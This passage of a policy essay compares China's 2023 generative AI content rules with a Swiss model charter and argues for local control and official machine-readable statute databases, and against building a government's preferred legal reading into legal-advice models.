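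China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI go much further. Article 4 requires services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits content that incites subversion of state power or undermines national unity. These duties bind every provider of such services in China, while the Swiss charter guides one model, which people are free to ignore or modify. A model for China is supposed to follow Chinese law, so a developer there can't treat the content rules as a separate political choice. But the rules can conflict with accurate legal advice, for instance if a user asks for the best arguments against the government's interpretation of the constitution.

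There is a good case for local control, with local sources, local reviewers and a public record of contested choices. Without it, a country's users depend on the interpretations and default assumptions of foreign developers, who answer to nobody in that country. Local lawyers are also more likely to notice when a model mistakes a minority view for settled law, or what a statute says for what happens in practice.

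It does not support building the government's preferred reading into a model. People use legal advice to challenge governments as well as to obey them, and a model that omits the challenger's argument can discourage people from bringing a claim. People can contest a government's reading in a statement or court filing, but in a model's weights it is hard to see and may remain after the government has lost an election.

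A state can help less intrusively by publishing every version of its statutes, with dates, in machine-readable form. Germany has no official database of this kind, so *Asking For An Old Friend* relied on buzer.de, a private website. An official database would let any developer supply the correct text for a given date, while leaving lawyers and courts free to argue about its meaning.
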